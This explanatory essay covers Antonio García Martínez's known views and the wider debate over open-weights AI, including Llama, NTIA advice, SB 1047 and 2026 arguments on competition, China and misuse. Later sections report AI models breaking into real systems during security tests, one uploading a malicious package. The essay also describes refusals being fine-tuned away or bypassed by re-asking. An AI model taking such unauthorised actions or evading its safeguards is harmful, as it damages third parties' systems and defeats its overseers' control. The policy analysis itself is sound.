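# Antonio García Martínez on open-source and open-weights AI

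## Who is Antonio García Martínez, and what is the dispute over open model weights?

Antonio García Martínez is a technology writer and entrepreneur, best known for *Chaos Monkeys* (2016), a memoir about his start-up and Facebook's advertising business around the time the company went public. He also co-hosted the podcast Moment of Zen. Since 2023, people who build, finance and write about technology have argued over whether companies that train powerful AI models should publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Meta, Facebook's parent company, published the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models and sell access. Defenders of open weights say that publishing them spreads power and keeps the market competitive. Critics answer that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights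 are published.

García Martínez studied physics at Berkeley and worked at Goldman Sachs from 2005 to 2008 as a pricing quant, building mathematical models of what securities are worth. In 2010 he co-founded AdGrok, whose software automated bidding for advertisements on Google. Twitter took on the AdGrok team the next year, but he went to Facebook. In a statement in TipRanks' *Coinbase acquires Spindl, terms not disclosed*, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase credits him with shipping Facebook's first keyword and audience targeting and its advertising exchange, FBX. He left Facebook in April 2013.

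In 2022 he founded Spindl, which places advertisements for blockchain applications and tracks which of them bring in users. Coinbase bought it in January 2025 for an undisclosed sum and put it under Base, Coinbase's blockchain platform (The Block, *Coinbase acquires web3 adtech platform Spindl*, 2025). García Martínez has been director of ads at Base since February 2025. None of these posts was at an AI lab. His inside knowledge of Facebook is about its advertising and predates the first Llama model by almost ten years.

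### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

A language model turns a prompt into an answer by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Customers of a closed model have no access to its weights. They type into a web page, or have a program send requests through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software call another), and the company's servers send back the result. The company can therefore log a request, refuse it, close the customer's account, or change the model at any time.

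*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes several ways that publishing the weights changes this arrangement. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it, prune it or merge it with another model. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. They can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. Academics and non-profits that could never afford to train a large model can examine how one works, which helps safety research as much as other research.

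The same access lets a user remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them. Users of closed models also get past these safeguards, by "jailbreaking" (wording a prompt so that the model answers what it should refuse) or by misusing the fine-tuning service that some companies sell. But the company that hosts a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them. Nobody can do this for downloaded weights, so a user can fine-tune the refusals away in private and share the altered model.

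A release is also permanent, because digital files copy perfectly. A developer can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take the weights down, but it can't remove the copies already on other people's disks. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. In practice, use of the largest models is easier to restrict because they need data-centre hardware. Their users often depend on commercial providers, and legal requests can reach those providers more easily than they can reach someone with a small model on a laptop.

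Some arrangements fall between fully closed and fully open. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, as Meta did at first, or widen access in stages so that problems surface before the general public has the model.

### Llama, and why its licence is not open source

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). Researchers could apply for access under a licence that forbade commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for public download, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation.

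After the leak, Meta began releasing model weights to the public deliberately. In July 2023 it offered Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, free to almost anyone, including businesses. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 and presented its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, as a match for the leading closed models. Smaller models also improved. NTIA's *Recommendations* notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

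Meta calls these models open source, and much of the press has followed it, but "open weights" is the accurate name. In the stricter sense, open source covers only software that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose, and Llama's licence doesn't allow all of that. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a version's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that grows past 700 million after the release keeps its rights, so in practice the clause applies to a handful of existing giants that compete with Meta. The licence also forbids a list of uses, and until version 3.1 it barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve rival language models. Meta has not published the training data either. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source,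 has rejected Meta's use of the term because an open-source licence may not discriminate among users or purposes.

For most users the difference is slight, because a small firm adapting Llama to its own work will never reach the 700-million-user limit. The difference matters more to the argument about power, because Meta kept the right to decide which of its largest rivals could build on its models. Outsiders also can modify Llama but cannot reproduce it without the data and the full training recipe.

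### Zuckerberg's reasons

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" alongside Llama 3.1. LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* quotes its broadest claim, that openness will ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Most of the letter is more commercial. Zuckerberg told developers that with Llama they could train models on their own data, keep that data private, avoid depending on one supplier, and run the 405-billion-parameter model at about half the cost of a closed one such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. His model was Linux, the free operating system that displaced the proprietary versions of Unix.

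Zuckerberg openly acknowledged Meta's own interest in releasing open models. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build and had cost it money, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again for AI. Meta also makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Doubters in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) argue that Meta had come late to the field and wanted to disrupt it with a free product. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a latecomer that sells something else has good reason to make its rivals' product cheap. Both imply that Meta would support open weights only as long as the strategy helped its business.

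On safety, Zuckerberg argued that many more people can inspect an open model, and that if everyone has models of similar strength, governments and large institutions with more computing power can hold off attackers who have less. The second argument depends on defenders being able to act as fast as attackers, and he gave no evidence in the letter that they can. He answered the objection that China would benefit by saying that China would probably steal closed models anyway, since the weights fit on a thumb drive. A year later, his position had shifted. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reports that Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of more advanced AI would require Meta to choose carefully what it released.

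### Biden's executive order

While Meta was releasing Llama, American officials were deciding whether to respond. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order introduced the category of the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

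Companies developing such models had to report to the government their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more careful rule, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Such a cutoff is called a compute threshold.

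No Llama model of the period reached it. A standard estimate puts training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a short piece of text. Llama 3.1's largest version had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is a little over a third of the threshold. The order would have required a developer above the threshold to file reports, but it did not restrict the release of weights. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and advise the president on open weights, and it named both the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove safeguards. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a Trump order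 of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

### The NTIA report

On 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 was released, NTIA published the advice that Biden's order had called for, drawing on 332 public comments. It asked how much "marginal risk" open weights add, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For future releases, it also counted only what they would add to the open models already in circulation, since restricting a capability that people have already downloaded achieves little.

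NTIA found too little evidence under that test either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave a would-be weapons maker more help than the internet already did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It recommended that the government gather evidence, set warning thresholds and keep the option of restricting later models, including by barring the publication of weights while allowing access through a company's servers.

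Under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability has been released, when a restriction no longer works. NTIA acknowledged this weakness and proposed monitoring closed models. If open models reach the same abilities months or years later, the gap, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", gives officials time to act. This works only if the gap lasts long enough and someone in government measures it, and NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. The report was only advisory, and the executive order behind it was revoked less than six months later.

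### California's SB 1047

California came closest to a binding rule. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by 29 August. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

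The bill limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer". A duty to shut down every copy would have ended open weights at this scale, because no developer could meet it. The bill also barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

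The important word for open weights is "derivative", which covered both unmodified copies and copies that someone else had lightly fine-tuned. The developer's tests also had to allow for users who removed the safeguards. Someone who fine-tuned a model became the responsible developer only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the fine-tuning. A company publishing weights therefore had to consider in advance what others might do with them, while a company with a closed model could rely partly on its own monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the liability as covering models that developers "directly control", which fits the shutdown duty but is too narrow for the rule on release.

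So SB 1047 would not have banned open weights, but it could have stopped a particular release. The state's attorney general could have enforced it by suing for damages, court orders and, in some cases, civil penalties. If a breach caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million on a $100 million training run. For a repeat offence, the limit rose to 30 percent. The bill's strictness would have depended on how courts interpreted "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care", but no court ever had to interpret them.

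Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open weights. He objected to the bill's threshold, arguing that size and cost are poor guides to danger, that small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no equivalent of SB 1047's bar on release.

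## What has he said about open AI models?

No statement by García Martínez about Llama or restricting model weights has been found, though he posts on X as @antoniogm and may have mentioned them there. The clearest evidence of his views on AI comes from two Moment of Zen episodes from early 2023. The show notes list the topics he argued about in short chapter titles, but don't include his words or reasons.

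### The January 2023 debate on AI and crypto

The podcast Moment of Zen released *The AI moment, AI vs crypto* on 29 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guests were Amjad Masad, who founded the coding company Replit, Flo Crivello, who founded the software company Teamflow, and Nathan Labenz, who was about to start an AI podcast. Meta announced the first LLaMA 26 days later, so the panel could not have discussed it.

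About an hour in, García Martínez and Crivello began to argue. One chapter title quotes a prediction that "all knowledge work will be automated in 20 years", and the next chapter, just over four minutes long, is titled "Antonio's AI skepticism", so he was probably disputing such forecasts. *The AI Moment*, a half-hour cut of the episode on Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, also lists his scepticism about transhumanism (the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits) and bounties (fixed payments for completing a task).

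These doubts do not show what he would think of open weights. Someone who expects little from AI might see no harm in publishing a model, or might find the dispute unimportant. He also expressed these doubts nearly four years ago, and AI has improved greatly since. It is unknown whether he has changed his mind.

The second half of the episode was about crypto. Crivello explained why he doubted its value, and within four minutes he and García Martínez were having what the notes call a "heated debate". Their co-host Dan Romero tried to calm everyone down. García Martínez then gave his view of crypto, and the panel had a 12-minute "brawl" over AI and Web3, a name for internet services built on blockchains. García Martínez had founded Spindl the year before, so his business depended on whether crypto had value.

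### The argument over AI doom

The second episode came out on 26 February 2023, two days after Meta announced LLaMA. Masad was again the guest, and the subjects included "AI doomerism", a dismissive name for the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. *Explore every episode of "Moment of Zen"* lists a 30-second chapter in which García Martínez "calls out" Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The conversation then turned to criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much AI safety research. It is unclear from the notes who made those criticisms.

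Rejecting Yudkowsky's forecast completely would not settle the question of open weights. A person can think human extinction very unlikely and still worry that a published model will help someone attack a power grid. SB 1047 covered harms of that size.

García Martínez was missing from several episodes that dealt more directly with the dispute over regulation. On 11 March 2023 the show interviewed two anonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological development and opposes most limits on AI. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* lists Romero, Labenz and co-host Erik Torenberg as the interviewers. García Martínez also missed the discussion of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. According to the notes to Moment of Zen's *AI open letter debate, "pausers", and what we're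 all scared of* (2023), he and Romero would be back the following week. In April 2024 the show rebroadcast a debate between e/acc and effective altruism from another podcast, Bankless, with Torenberg as one of the speakers. The arguments in these episodes are not evidence of García Martínez's views, and co-hosting the show does not make him a supporter of e/acc.

### Competition, decentralization, China and the closed labs

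The January 2023 panel spent more than eight minutes on whether established companies or start-ups would make the money from AI, but the notes don't include García Martínez's answer. In March 2024 he, Romero and Torenberg discussed the American antitrust case against Apple, according to Moment of Zen. That case concerns Apple's control over the iPhone, which Zuckerberg gave as a reason for making Llama open, but the notes don't include García Martínez's position on the case.

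His work in crypto is only weak evidence that he favours decentralized AI, because someone can want decentralized blockchains without caring much about open models. A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check together. When a company publishes a model's weights, it still decides what to train and whether to release the next version.

He has made no known remark on open models and national competitiveness. Moment of Zen covered AI and US-China relations in August 2024, but that conversation was between Torenberg, Labenz and the economist Samuel Hammond.

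García Martínez is also not known to have expressed distrust of OpenAI, Anthropic or other closed labs. His closest known views on the subject concern free speech. In December 2022, the Newcomer podcast episode *This Monolithic Other That Is Acting in Some Dark Confederacy* introduced him as "a defender of the so-called free speech regime", as part of a series of conversations about how social networks moderate what people post. Someone who objects to a social network deciding what its users may say might also object to an AI company deciding what its model will answer, which would be a natural argument for open weights. He is not known to have made that argument.

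### What he might gain

García Martínez's years working on advertising at Facebook could have influenced his view of open models in either direction. He would easily understand why Meta could afford to give Llama away, but he might also doubt that Meta was doing it for the public's benefit.

His interest in crypto is more direct. As director of ads at Base, Coinbase's blockchain, he has a professional stake in more people and companies using it. AI could increase that use if programs begin making payments there for their users. But a program can send a payment whether it runs on Llama or on a closed model from OpenAI, so this interest gives him little reason to prefer open weights.

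## How well do the arguments for open weights stand up?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. PPC Land recounts subsequent reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains most of the arguments for open weights and asks officials to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Coinbase, where García Martínez works, also signed, but that is not evidence of his own opinion.

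Anthropic was the only frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since both still make their money by selling access to closed models.

### Competition

A company that publishes a model's weights usually stops being the model's only seller. When Meta released its largest open model in October 2026, seven outside platforms offered it the same day. A customer unhappy with one platform could move to another and keep the same model, or buy the hardware and run the model without any of them.

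Open models are also cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At list prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

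Some of that difference may be because the open models came out four or five months after the closed ones, and AI prices fall quickly. Closed labs also undercut each other, so open weights are one of several sources of pressure on prices. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling small closed models at ten cents per million input tokens, according to the price list that Willison (2026) compiled.

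The more distinctive benefit of open weights is protection against dependence on a single supplier. DeepSeek more than doubled its list prices for output in August 2026, the first such rise for an open model according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but other hosts remained free to charge less for the same weights. Governments can also interrupt supply. The Trump administration temporarily restricted Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and Kwok (2026), in *La IA de código abierto es una cobertura imperfecta*, argues that this gave companies and foreign governments a new reason to want models they can run themselves. Kwok calls open weights an imperfect hedge because a closed lab sells its model together with the chips, storage and service guarantees that a self-hosting customer has to arrange. Consistent with this, open models reached production 12 percentage points less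 often than closed ones in Mozilla's survey of developers, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing.

The main weakness of the competition argument is that a company can stop releasing weights whenever it likes. Meta did so on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, its first new model since Llama 4 a year earlier, without releasing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models later. The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Llama's restrictions. Meta trained it by distillation, meaning that it learned from the outputs of a larger model, the closed Muse Spark.

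Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta also promised to open a full-sized model, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that this was Muse Spark 1.2 under another name. Meta had been selling access to that version since 5 August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms", so the company returned to more restrictive licensing for its more valuable model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Meta had meanwhile launched version 1.3 and would not say whether it would ever publish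 those weights.

Supporters can reply that nobody has to depend on Meta. Chinese companies kept publishing weights while Meta held back, and Amazon released a stronger American open model, Ergo, on 1 December. A downloaded model also keeps working after its developer loses interest, although it falls further behind newer models every month. Open weights therefore protect customers well against price rises and the sudden withdrawal of a model they already use, but don't guarantee that anyone will publish the next one.

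### Concentrated power and distrust of the labs

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a political argument for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was answering a white paper on regulating frontier AI, which proposed safety standards for the strongest models and possibly a licence to develop them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard (2023) argued that such rules would create a greater danger than the one they were meant to prevent.

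He reasons that a large AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer. Nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer will never send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the whole model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Anyone else who wants that power must spend about $100 million on training, Howard's figure for 2023, or steal the weights. He feared that the few groups able to do either could become more powerful than any state. A licensing board would add to the problem, because established companies could use it to keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture.

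Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of models rather than their development. For example, someone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass a safety check first.

His argument is strongest against a rule that requires proof of safety, but many proposals require less. For example, a developer could have met SB 1047's standard of "unreasonable risk" without proving that nobody would ever misuse the model.

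A bigger problem is that publishing weights leaves much of the concentration in place. People who download the weights get a finished model but not the means to train its successor. Howard acknowledged that few companies have those means. He pointed out that Google had more data than anyone else, made its own chips and ran its own data centres, and that better AI helps its owners build better AI. Llama's missing training data is also typical. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

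Howard hoped that volunteers might close the gap by pooling the graphics chips in their gaming computers, as they had done for scientific projects such as Folding@home, but the leading open models of 2026 still come from companies. Moonshot is better evidence for his side. Interconnects, an AI newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the company as rivalling Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". If so, companies outside the three or four richest labs can also train a frontier model.

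Open weights do spread control over how people use a model. Howard warned that if people get their information through a secret model, its owner could shape what they believe and censor what it pleased. Anyone who can run a model privately is much less exposed to that, even if the model is a few months out of date. Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a small newspaper could keep its own copy. This is a real gain for someone who distrusts closed labs, even if ordinary people can't train models themselves.

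Howard also thought society had time to learn before regulating. He cited a forecast of a less than 1 percent chance that transformative artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most human work) would arrive by 2043. But many people building AI now think time is short. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

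### China and the American lead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He took an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

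Such a lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag may be longer.

Chinese models also lead in use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla's figures for August 2026 show that eight of the ten most used models there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

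Supporters of American openness conclude that Washington should help its own companies catch up. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that a country leads in AI by getting it into factories, hospitals and schools, and that restrictions would push innovation abroad. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in an essay published with Muse Glimmer. Nolan reports that he opposed blocking foreign open models and asked the government to remove obstacles for American developers, including obstacles to obtaining training data.

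But Chinese companies can download American weights as easily as anyone else. At present they would gain little, because Ergo is weaker than what Moonshot already has. For the same reason, developers who care mainly about performance have little reason to switch from Kimi to Ergo. An American company could win those developers with a much stronger open model, close to the best closed ones, but Chinese labs would also learn the most from such a model. They could distil it on their own machines, where no American company could notice and cut them off.

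Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the goal. If the goal is for the world to build on American software, sharing with rivals is tolerable, and Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that China would steal closed models anyway. If the goal is a military lead, sharing does much more harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cares most about the military lead. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army.

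Amodei therefore wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on "industrial-scale distillation", which he believed could bring Chinese labs within a few months of American ones. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal way of improving models and want narrower legal remedies for abuses. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since distillation lets competitors imitate its products cheaply. Raschka's figures show that American open models trail, but they don't settle the dispute, because a supporter of export controls can accept that without wanting more American open models.

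### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei began his statement by saying that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he also rejected the accusation that he was protecting his company's closed business from competition. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out an attack. He objected to releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards or monitor how people use them.

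The signatories of the July letter concede this point. AISI's tests show that the remaining safeguards do little. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, but users can often fine-tune that away too.

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. AISI tested GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, on 70 short hacking problems, and it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer test, models tried to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether a model could break into a well-guarded company.

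AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months, using a different index and the newer GLM-5.3. The two methods differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since the summer. Both suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Raschka found a gap of three months. Defenders who have access to the best closed models therefore have roughly half a year to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use similar abilities without supervision.

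A six-month lag gives little protection if the model that is behind can already do damage. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the update. An attacker can find a flaw by studying its fix, and an AI model shortens the time needed to exploit it.

Real attacks also provide evidence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency found that attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but found no new kinds, and said that good security practice would stop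 nearly all of them. Open models are therefore part of the problem, but the finding doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened without them, since some of the attackers would presumably have bought illicit access instead.

### Would defenders gain more?

The letter's signatories reply that defenders need strong models as much as attackers do. The hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

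Amodei expects the imbalance to be worse in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. One answer is to leave the dangerous parts of biology out of an open model's training data. antirez (Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis) thinks this would work well because a model with no grounding in a field can't learn it from a prompt. Amodei also sees promise in related methods. Neither has shown that a determined group couldn't put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which Howard thought anyone with the weights could do.

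Sanfilippo's larger objection is that critics focus on the wrong risk. He believes AI may be very dangerous, but expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab while its staff test a new model. An open model usually appears after its developer has tested it and after similar closed models have been on sale for months. A closed model's weights fit on a few disks, and one disloyal employee could leak them before the model has been tested or any similar model is on sale.

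Events in 2026 support the first part of this. Besides the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In August, Meta confirmed that a Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a similar mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) points out that Zuckerberg published the essay five days after that news.

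These incidents are a good reason to distrust a lab that says its models are safe because it keeps the weights private. But they are a poor argument for open weights, because a company that plans to publish a model runs the same risk while building and testing it. Muse Spark was closed when the break-in happened, and ten weeks after Meta confirmed the break-in, anyone could download a version of the model. The incidents also weaken Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because all of these models did their damage during testing. Rules that apply only to finished products would not have covered that testing.

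Sanfilippo wants an international safety body to judge the strongest models, so that no company evaluates its own. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. The signatories of the July letter also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule can work for a closed model, since its owner can switch it off after the first serious harm. With open weights, thousands of people may already have the model before any harm is demonstrated, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones.
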